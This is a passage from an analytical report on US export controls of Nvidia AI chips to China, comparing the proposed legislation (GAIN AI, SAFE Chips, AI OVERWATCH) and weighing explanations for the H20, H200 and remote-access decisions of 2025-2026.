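This sounds simpler than it is. ChinaTalk's central estimates put China's own chips at 904,000 H100-equivalents and its legal imports at 460,000, or 1.36 million together. Its figure for all the computing power available to China, 2.8 million, was about an eighth of the world total. If the United States has half of that total, it has about 11.2 million:

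1.36 million ÷ 11.2 million ≈ 12%

China would already be over the limit, so BIS could not license any chips. But the lower ends of ChinaTalk's ranges for the two sources give 8.5%, which would allow BIS to license about 165,000 H200s.

The result is different if only chips produced in 2026 count. If half of Nvidia's output of 23 million H100-equivalents goes to American data centres, a 10% limit is 1.15 million. Huawei's output takes up 880,000 of that, leaving room for 270,000 H200s. This calculation leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and American chips from companies other than Nvidia. By May 2026, BIS had approved about 880,000 American chips for China.

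Moolenaar's total also leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, which together make up about half of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million. Counting them would make the limit more meaningful but much harder to measure.

Together, the two limits give Beijing a reason not to misreport Huawei's output. If it exaggerates output to qualify for better American chips, it uses up more of its 10% and has less room for imports. If it hides output to make room for more imports, it may only be allowed to buy worse chips.

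### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act, proposed by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, used a different trigger, a shortage of chips in the United States. Its stated policy, as printed in the Congressional Record (2025), was to deny China chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more and to restrict weaker ones while American buyers were waiting for the same chips.

The Senate passed the measure in 2025 in its version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that congressional negotiators dropped it from the final bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. A year later, Banks told Jensen Huang at a Senate hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the measure.

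In *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Banks's office wrote that the H200 rule had adopted the bill's core principles. The closest match is the rule's certification that sales to China will not delay American orders.

### The SAFE Chips Act

On 4 December 2025, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act. For 30 months, the Commerce Department would have to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea any AI chips more advanced than those they could already buy. It could then change the limits, but only after briefing Congress.

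The bill's trigger is a date, so nobody would need to estimate Huawei's output. Four days later Trump announced the H200 sales, which the bill would have blocked. The bill was not among the three chip measures that congressional leaders had agreed by December 2026 to put in the defence bill.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, modelled his AI OVERWATCH Act on the law for arms sales. The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress 30 days before licensing a chip like the H200 for China, and Congress could pass a resolution in that time to block the sale. The department would have to refuse licences for the most powerful chips. Mast's committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026.

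Banks and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April. Leaving aside some extra tests for smaller, denser chips, it sorted data-centre chips as follows:

| Chip | Treatment |
|---|---|
| TPP of 21,000 or more | Banned |
| TPP of 4,800 or more, first marketed after 1 January 2026 | Banned |
| TPP of 4,800 to 21,000, first marketed earlier | 30 days' notice to Congress |
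| Lower TPP, but memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second | 30 days' notice to Congress |

The 21,000 limit matches the one in the H200 rule. The stricter treatment of new chips would stop Nvidia from designing a product just below the limit, but it would also rule out a licence for a new chip with a third of the H200's processing power, even though the H200 itself could get one.

Before each approval, the department would have to certify that the sale would not hurt America's advantage in total installed processing power. This resembles Moolenaar's 10% limit but sets no number. Read literally, the requirement rules out every sale, because any chip sent to China narrows the lead slightly, but an official who reads it loosely could certify almost any sale.

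Congress's power to block sales may also matter less than it appears. Khawam counts about 300 attempts to stop arms sales under the law Mast based his bill on. None succeeded, because a president can veto the resolution. In practice, Congress influences arms sales through confidential talks before the formal notice. Khawam doubts that similar talks would develop over chips while the administration opposed the bill's purpose.

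The notice would still have some value because the details of the 2026 approvals stayed confidential for so long. Under the Senate bill, the relevant committees would have learned the quantity, the buyer and the department's reasoning before each approval.

### Supporters, opponents and the 2026 defence bill

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group linked to the think tank FDD, supported the bill partly because it would protect American buyers from shortages. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances AI OVERWATCH Act* also lists Americans for Responsible Innovation and the conservative group American Compass among the bill's backers.

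Huang and David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, opposed the bill. Shortly before the committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks on it within two days, and two of the posts contained the same typo. Mast blamed Nvidia, but nobody has shown who organised the campaign.

In July 2026 Banks got a version into the Senate's defence bill. His office said the measure would ban sales of the most advanced chips for 18 months and require the Commerce Department to certify that sales of weaker ones would not reduce American supply. Banks presented this as support for Trump's existing policy of withholding Blackwells. But the bill would stop Trump from changing that policy, which helps explain why the White House had objected.

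Beijing denounced the chip measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In September, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the measures.

Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. The package would combine AI OVERWATCH with the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking exported chips, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking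 equipment. It would include the 18-month ban and the 30-day review. The final text was still unpublished on 4 December, so none of this was law.

### Four practical tests

| Proposal | Can officials observe the indicator? | Who could manipulate it? | How fast can it change? | Room for trade talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding scale | Chip quality, yes; output, only roughly | Beijing, or US officials choosing a convenient comparison | At any time | Almost unlimited |
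| Rolling threshold | Quality, yes; output and total computing power, only roughly | Beijing, though the two limits partly offset each other | Yearly | Below both limits |
| GAIN AI | Yes, with access to order books | American buyers and Nvidia | As orders change | For weaker chips, when no American is waiting |
| SAFE Chips | Yes, it is a date | Nobody | After 30 months | None for better chips |
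| AI OVERWATCH | Chip performance, yes; effect on the US lead, a judgement | Chip designers | After 18 months for the ban, in the 2026 defence bill | H200-class chips, after 30 days |

Rules based on dates or a chip's total processing performance (TPP) are the easiest to check, but they don't account for whether an American chip would replace a Huawei chip or add to China's supply. Moolenaar's threshold does, but it relies on production estimates that differed by a factor of four in 2025. An intelligence assessment might narrow that range, but BIS would then be setting a public limit using evidence that companies could not examine.

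Under GAIN AI, American companies could keep the queue long by ordering more chips than they needed, and they would have more reason to do so if the delay also hurt Chinese competitors. Nvidia could avoid the queue by making a weak chip only for China, such as the H20, since no American buyer would be waiting for "those same chips".

Khawam writes that companies could not design future chips to get around AI OVERWATCH. Under the Senate's April text, they could design chips that avoid the ban, though not the review. A new chip with the H20's TPP of 2,368 would fall just below 2,400, the bill's lowest limit for a chip of that density, but its fast memory would still trigger notice to Congress. A bigger gap is the exemption for chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than three million Nvidia graphics cards, and a seller might argue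 that such cards are for workstations.

McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, rejects all such compromises. He thinks no policy that permits sales to China can be both enforceable and safe, so he would ban all AI chip exports there. A ban would remove the need to measure Huawei's output, but it would also block sales of chips that China could easily replace.

### The administration's case for discretion

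The simplest argument for discretion is that a president can trade access to chips for concessions, and Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip." If a law had banned the H20 in 2025, Trump could not have offered it while American factories were short of Chinese rare earths. Under AI OVERWATCH he could still offer H200s, but Beijing would know that Congress might object. But a legal limit can sometimes help a negotiator, because Beijing has less reason to demand Blackwells from a president who cannot supply them.

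The administration also argues that a rigid ban would hand China's market to Huawei. Todd Young, a Republican senator, told Semafor in *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* that he did not want China to have chips close to the best, but also feared that Huawei would step "into the breach". Officials with discretion can respond to a new Huawei chip within weeks, while Congress may take years to revise a law. In 1998, for example, Congress moved commercial satellites to the stricter controls used for weapons, and it restored the president's power to move them only in 2013.

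Sacks also objected on constitutional grounds, replying "Correct" to a social media post that called AI OVERWATCH an attack on presidential authority. Khawam answers that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and that presidents control exports under laws Congress passed. Congress can therefore limit that authority, though this does not settle whether it should.

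Discretion can still produce tight controls. Trump used it to withhold Blackwells, and Lutnick told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia "must live with" detailed licence terms. The administration could also publish its evidence and still decide every licence itself. For example, it could release the two assessments that the Senate's April bill would have required from the Commerce Department: a comparison of Chinese and American chip production, and a judgement on whether China would scale back its own chip programme if it could buy American chips.

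## Comparing the decisions: which explanations fit

No written rule tied chip sales to anything happening in China, so officials' reasons have to be inferred. Officials made most of their public statements to defend decisions they had already taken. Insiders can describe the discussions, but they choose what to reveal and usually stay anonymous. The order of events can rule out a cause but seldom proves one.

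### The four questions in one table

The table applies the questions from the opening section to eight decisions. The last column is a judgement, since nobody can rerun the decisions to test the explanations.

| Decision | Closest thing to an indicator | Named beforehand? | Measured? | Moved before the decision? | Would the opposite reading have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting the Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Chips reaching China through other countries | No | No official count | Probably up | Unclear, since BIS also feared theft of models |
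| Blocking the H20, April 2025 | Chinese orders, set against the supercomputer threshold | The threshold, yes | Orders, yes; actual clusters, no | Yes, up | Possibly |
| Dropping the Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | None | No | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Releasing the H20, July 2025 | An equivalent Huawei chip | No | Quality, yes; output, disputed | No | Probably not |
| Launching the export programme, July 2025 | Foreign dependence on Chinese AI | No | No | Unknown | Probably not |
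| Withholding Blackwell chips, October 2025 | Their lead over Chinese chips | No | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Approving the H200, December 2025 | Huawei's systems and expected output | No | Reportedly, but unpublished | Output estimates, yes; systems, no | Possibly |
| Restricting remote access, November 2026 | Smuggling and foreign rentals | No | Outside estimates only | Probably up | Probably |

No decision passes on all four questions. The H20 block and the November 2026 rule come closest, and both tightened the controls. That may be because restrictions tend to start with officials who must fit their reasons to a regulation, whereas Trump announced the H200 sale himself and Nvidia was the first to announce the H20's release. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reported that specialist staff were leaving the government in large numbers, which slowed work on a long-term strategy for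 chip exports, and that Jensen Huang had bypassed the bureaucracy by dealing directly with the president. But eight decisions are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the May 2025 repeal scores worst even though it came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

### What changed between April and July

The H20 offers the clearest comparison because the chip, the president, and the commerce and treasury secretaries were the same when the policy was reversed three months later. A cause that stayed constant cannot explain the reversal by itself.

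That weakens most of the candidate explanations. Huawei's best chip had not improved, and the H20 was as useful in a supercomputer in July as in April. Officials already believed in keeping Chinese developers on American technology. Marco Rubio became acting national security adviser in May, replacing Mike Waltz, but he opposed Huang's Blackwell request in October, so he is not an obvious reason for the release. Huang met Trump on 10 July, four days before Nvidia's announcement, but he had also dined at Mar-a-Lago shortly before the block.

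The trade dispute had changed a great deal since officials wrote to Nvidia. China had only just imposed its rare earth controls then, and factories stopped work in the following weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the chip decision directly to rare earths, telling Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" (The Sun Malaysia, *Nvidia's AI chip resumption to China tied to rare earths talks*). Beijing was making concessions too. The day before the H20 announcement, according to Rhodium Group, China's competition regulator conditionally approved a purchase between two American firms, the chip-design software company Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys. Rhodium suspects that Beijing did this in return for the easing of controls on design software, so the approval is evidence of bargaining in general, not of a concession made in exchange for the H20.

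It is harder to say whether officials blocked the H20 to have something to trade. According to Rhodium, they first said so in July. The timing gives their account some support, because the United States sent Nvidia the letter on 9 April, the same day it raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%. By late July, BIS had also not published a regulation to make the letters' restrictions permanent, which would make sense if it expected to withdraw them.

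But the administration was already planning to restrict the H20 before that day. NPR reported on 9 April that it had paused those plans. The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table* (2025), from an Australian think tank, notes that officials had also said repeatedly that controls on chips like the H20 were not negotiable. Most likely, officials wanted the restriction for security reasons, the tariff fight removed the main argument for waiting, and negotiators later found a use for the restriction. This explanation is partly a guess, but it doesn't require anyone to have planned the whole sequence in April.

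### Does one rule permit both the H20 and the H200?

In July Lutnick described the policy in two ways that no longer agreed in December. One was based on a ranking of Nvidia's products. Fox Business' *Nvidia's chips to China* quotes him as saying, "We don't sell them our best stuff, not our second-best," before he called the H20 the fourth-best. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's second-best generation, so selling it broke that rule, or at least stretched it badly.

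He also described the goal as staying one step ahead of what China could build. This table compares three Nvidia chips with Huawei's Ascend 910C, and a ratio of 1 means the two chips are equal.

| Chip | TPP ratio | Memory bandwidth ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.2 | 1.25 | Blocked in April, released in July |
| H200 | 1.3 | 1.5 | Approved in December |
| B30A (half a B300) | 2.5 | 1.25 | Withheld in October |

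A single limit set anywhere between 1.3 and 2.5 times the total processing performance (TPP) of Huawei's 910C would allow both the H20 and the H200 and exclude the B30A. The South China Morning Post puts the 910C's TPP at 12,800 instead of 12,032, but this lowers the H200's ratio only to about 1.24, so the result does not depend on a precise figure.

The same rule would also have permitted the H200 in July, when the 910C was just as good, and the H20 in April, when officials blocked it. The rule can justify the December sale, but it doesn't explain why officials first offered a chip with less than a sixth of the H200's processing power.

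The size of the step also depends on which performance figures are used. If the 910C delivers only about 60% of the H100's performance, the H200 leads it in practice by at least two thirds, not one third. The exclusion of the B30A likewise depends on the method of counting. Its TPP at 8 bits is 2,500 × 8 = 20,000, just under the limit of 21,000 that BIS adopted in January 2026, but it exceeds the limit because BIS counts its faster 4-bit mode. Lutnick's phrase fits all of these readings, and he never said which he meant.

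### The case that Huawei's progress mattered

The best evidence that an indicator influenced any of the loosening decisions comes from Bloomberg's *Trump’s Reprieve for Nvidia’s H200 Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Its source said that officials had compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's Blackwell system, and that the forecast of a few million 910Cs in 2026 gave the decision "a sense of urgency". These details are much more specific than a general appeal to American leadership.

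Officials had made this argument before December. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had cited Huawei's growing strength as a reason for releasing the H20 in July, Wccftech reported, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made a similar point.

Expectations about Huawei had also risen. In September, Patel and colleagues put Huawei's 2025 output at four times the official forecast of 200,000. Gulf News reported in *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* that Huawei planned to roughly double its 910C output in 2026. Washington therefore became willing to sell stronger chips while estimates of Huawei's output were rising, which is what a sliding scale would produce.

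Critics have good reasons, above all the memory shortage, to think that the officials' figure of a few million was wrong. But the figure could still have led to the decision if the people deciding believed it.

### The case that the reasons came afterwards

On the record, Trump defended the H200 sale by citing jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers. The Huawei explanation came from one anonymous person within a day or so of the announcement, which had already drawn heavy criticism. A source defending the decision would want it to look carefully studied.

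The timing also fits this explanation poorly. CloudMatrix had been public knowledge since April, so if its performance made the H200 safe to sell, the H200 was already safe in July, when Lutnick was reassuring people that China would get only the fourth-best chip. The explanation also conflicts with Huawei's own plans. Phillips-Robins noted in December that the company did not expect to produce a chip matching the H200 until late 2027. He also cited public estimates that American firms would make at least 50 times as many chips as Chinese firms in 2026, after adjusting for performance.

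Nvidia's request probably came before the comparison with Huawei. Some officials saw the H200 as a compromise after the company pushed to sell a version of Blackwell, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*, and Huang met Trump privately a few days before the announcement. On this account, officials were choosing which Nvidia chip to allow, and the comparison helped them decide.

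Nvidia itself gave the government estimates of Huawei's chip output. The Wire China describes a report in which Nvidia said Huawei would sell a million AI chips in 2025. The report forecast that production of the 910C would reach 50,000 a month, or 600,000 a year, and that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would be making several million of the weaker 910Bs by 2027. Nobody has shown that officials took their figure of a few million from Nvidia, and the two forecasts cover different chips and years. But Nvidia stood to gain billions from a high estimate, and the government published nothing that outsiders could compare with Nvidia's figures.

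This explanation is also weak because the same Chinese progress had already led to the opposite policy. DeepSeek's success persuaded some people in Washington that the controls should cover the H20 as well, and in May BIS responded to Huawei's chips by warning companies around the world about using them. Whether an official responds to Huawei's progress by selling more or restricting more depends on what the official already believes about the controls.

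Nvidia's request probably started the process, Beijing's rejection of the H20 made a stronger chip seem worth offering, and the assessment of Huawei helped determine how strong. A much lower estimate of Huawei's output might have led to a weaker chip or a smaller quota. But Trump would have been very unlikely to refuse Huang altogether, since he had released the H20 when the official forecast for Huawei was 200,000 chips.

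### Five explanations and eight decisions

| Decision | Chinese chip capability | Security risk | Trade bargaining | Revenue and lobbying | New government's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting the Diffusion Rule | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor | Not applicable |
| Blocking the H20 | Poor | Good | Partial | Poor | Poor |
| Dropping the Diffusion Rule | Poor | Poor | Partial | Partial | Good |
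| Releasing the H20 | Poor | Poor | Good | Partial | Partial |
| Launching the export programme | Poor | Poor | Partial | Partial | Good |
| Withholding Blackwell chips | Partial | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Approving the H200 | Partial | Poor | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Restricting remote access | Poor | Good | Poor | Partial | Poor |

These ratings are judgements, and switching freely between five explanations can account for almost any eight decisions. A more useful test is where each explanation would have predicted the wrong decision.

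**Chinese chip capability.** If officials had based their decisions on how capable Huawei's chips were, they would not have changed the H20 rules between April and July. The January 2026 limit does not fit this explanation either, because BIS set it just above an AMD product.

**Security risk** fits every restriction and none of the relaxations. The conflict between security concerns and relaxation was most obvious on 8 December 2025. That morning, federal prosecutors in Houston announced that they had disrupted an operation to smuggle H100s and H200s to China, as the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* points out. Later that day, Trump said China could buy H200s. A government can consistently punish unlicensed sales while licensing others, but officials could hardly have thought the chip itself too dangerous for China.

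**Trade bargaining.** If Trump had treated every export control as something to trade away, he would have been tempted to offer Blackwells in Busan, but he made no such offer. In December he approved the H200 without any visible concession in return. Supporters of the trade explanation can say that he wanted to keep relations with China calm. Ryan Hass, a former American diplomat quoted by TTNews, thought Trump was more interested in opportunities for American business and in avoiding conflict with China than in great-power competition. That may well be true, but a wish for good relations could explain a concession at almost any time.

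Trump's general attitude is easier to establish. Dominic Chiu, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Bloomberg Law in July 2025 that the president was "not ideologically fixated on the need to have controls everywhere". That flexibility made a trade possible whenever Beijing had enough leverage to demand one.

**Revenue and lobbying.** The government's 15% share did not cause the H20's release, or at least there is no sign of it, because it emerged in August, after officials had promised the licences. The 25% charge was part of the H200 announcement from the start. Bloomberg Intelligence put potential H200 sales in China at about $10 billion a year, so the charge might have raised:

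$10 billion × 25% = $2.5 billion a year

That is about 0.05% of federal revenue, so raising money is a weak reason for changing a national security policy. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) gives more attention to the danger that a government able to charge any price for a licence can use it as leverage over the company.

Huang failed in April, succeeded in July, failed with Blackwell in October and got part of what he wanted in December. Lobbying helps explain why Trump kept reconsidering Nvidia's chips and why a compromise took the form of a particular Nvidia product. But Huang saw Trump so often that a meeting would have preceded almost any decision, so the meetings alone are poor evidence of his influence. Chen Li, of the Beijing think tank Anbound, thinks lobbyists win commercial concessions within existing security limits but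 do not change the basic direction of policy, which is consistent with the October refusal.

**A new government's beliefs.** Biden's officials wanted the largest possible lead in computing power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, expressed a different goal: "Winning the AI race = market share." *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (Hiscott, 2025) contrasts the two approaches. Someone who shares Krishnan's goal will see the Diffusion Rule's caps as lost sales and a Huawei sale in Malaysia as a defeat.

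This accounts well for the repeal and the export programme, and it helps explain why officials could regard the H20 as a small concession. But it can explain reversals within one administration only if the people with influence changed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described several competing factions shortly before the repeal. Marco Rubio, Jamieson Greer and Lutnick successfully opposed Huang's request in October, but the supporters of selling prevailed in December. No insider has publicly explained how the balance of influence shifted in those six weeks.

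The H200 decision is the only one in the table with no explanation rated good and four rated partial. It may have had several causes, or the decisive cause may still be private.

### Analysts who see a strategy

Some analysts think the changes form a fairly consistent policy of selling older chips and keeping the best. Ray Wang, by then at the research firm SemiAnalysis, called the H200 sale a form of "calibrated containment" in The Star's *Does Trump’s Nvidia chip flip reveal anxieties on both sides* (2026). He thought it broadly matched the administration's stated approach of allowing weaker or downgraded chips. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University, described a "tiered high wall" that blocks the top technology but lets through products that are controllable and commercially valuable, though he expected the policy to be volatile and transactional.

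Chinese observers often saw a strategy aimed at their chip industry. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thought Washington mainly wanted to slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency in chips, and many Chinese commentators called the H200 a Trojan horse. Sacks himself said something similar. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) also considers the export programme, and describes a dual-track policy that combines tiered review of chip exports with the sale of complete American systems.

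The decisions of October and December 2025 support this reading. Officials refused the B30A, allowed the H200, and told Bloomberg's source that Americans would have an 18-month advantage in available chips. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) likewise describe the current rules as an effort to keep China's chips a generation behind. They argue that officials should instead protect America's lead in total computing power.

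The H20 block does not fit a strategy of withholding the newest generation of chips. Officials stopped sales of a chip far below the limit that such a strategy would set, then presented its release as a concession. Trump also raised the idea of selling Blackwells in August and again in October, so he seems to have been less committed to any such strategy than his cabinet was.

Nvidia's first Blackwell systems reached customers around the end of 2024, so a fixed 18-month lag would have made them eligible for China by about the middle of 2026. That did not happen. Officials may have had the gap between generations in mind instead, in which case Blackwell would become eligible when Rubin replaces it. The same rule could then release much more computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* calculated that if BIS applied its 50% cap to the latest Blackwell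 chips in 2027, China could buy 2.5 million of them, which would increase the computing power it installed that year more than tenfold.

Other analysts see no strategy. The Council called the H200 rule "strategically incoherent" because BIS acknowledged the dangers of exporting such chips and then created a way to export them. Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing* quotes Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, who blamed the loss of expertise and said the government's specialists in AI, chips and chipmaking tools "were all fired or quit early last year". Companies were left trying to work out American policy from the president's social media posts.

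Rhodium's account falls between these views. It distinguishes foundational controls, which are meant to hold back China's chip industry over the long term, from transactional ones, which the administration imposes as bargaining tools. It classes controls on chipmaking equipment as foundational and the brief restriction on design software as transactional. Rhodium thought the administration was pursuing both kinds at once without much coordination, and that the H20 had made the distinction less clear.

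That was a good description in July 2025, but the line between containment measures and bargaining chips then moved again. Rhodium had classed a planned rule on companies owned by blacklisted Chinese firms as a containment measure. The administration issued the rule in September, then agreed in Busan to suspend it for a year in return for critical minerals. So a control can begin as part of a long-term strategy and become a bargaining chip when the other side's pressure is strong enough, as may have happened with the H20 restrictions.

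Phillips-Robins raised the possibility that Trump was seeking a broad rapprochement between the great powers. The National Security Strategy published in late 2025 gives this some support, since it no longer treated China as the main foreign policy challenge and called for a "mutually advantageous" economic relationship. The continued ban on Blackwells and the rule that followed in November 2026 count against this explanation.

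### Where the November 2026 rule fits

Security risk best explains the content of the remote access rule. BIS targeted smuggling and renting, two ways of getting around the existing controls, and evidence of both had grown. BIS did not mention Huawei's output, and the rule offered Beijing nothing. Nvidia stood to lose sales to foreign data centres. American cloud companies benefited from the exemption for US-headquartered firms, so commercial interests may have influenced the details.

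A change in the government's beliefs does not explain the new rule well, because the same administration had dropped the Diffusion Rule. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the new rule even restored some Biden-era limits, which the government had not been fully enforcing, on Chinese shell companies that make chips at TSMC and Samsung.

The Nvidia scandal cannot have started the work. The House had passed a bill to control remote access ten months earlier, in January 2026. On 26 February, the White House office that reviews regulations announced that it had received a rule from BIS to replace the Diffusion Rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal rulemaking. In May, BIS confirmed its existing controls on Chinese companies abroad.

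But the February draft may have been quite different. Its title was "AI Action Plan Implementation", and the government had promised in its regulatory agenda a streamlined way to deploy American AI securely abroad. The rule that appeared nine months later, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, was named after remote access. The Megaspeed affair and pressure from Congress are both possible reasons for the change in emphasis or urgency. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of "intense congressional oversight" among the circumstances in which the rule came out. There is no good way to choose between these explanations until the earlier draft is published.

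The rule also supports analysts who see a strategy of withholding the best chips. In December 2025, the month Trump said China could not have Blackwells, Tencent gained access to 15,000 B200s in Japan. As long as Chinese companies could rent such chips, the policy only partly kept them a generation behind. Closing that route makes the policy more consistent. But a government with a clear strategy would probably have closed it before offering the H200, and the rule counts total TPP without distinguishing between old and new generations.

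Licensing decisions will be a better test of these explanations than the text. If BIS lets Chinese companies rent H200s but not Blackwells, that would be good evidence that the policy is based on chip generations. If approvals instead speed up before summits and stop during disputes over rare earths, trade bargaining will again look like the better explanation.
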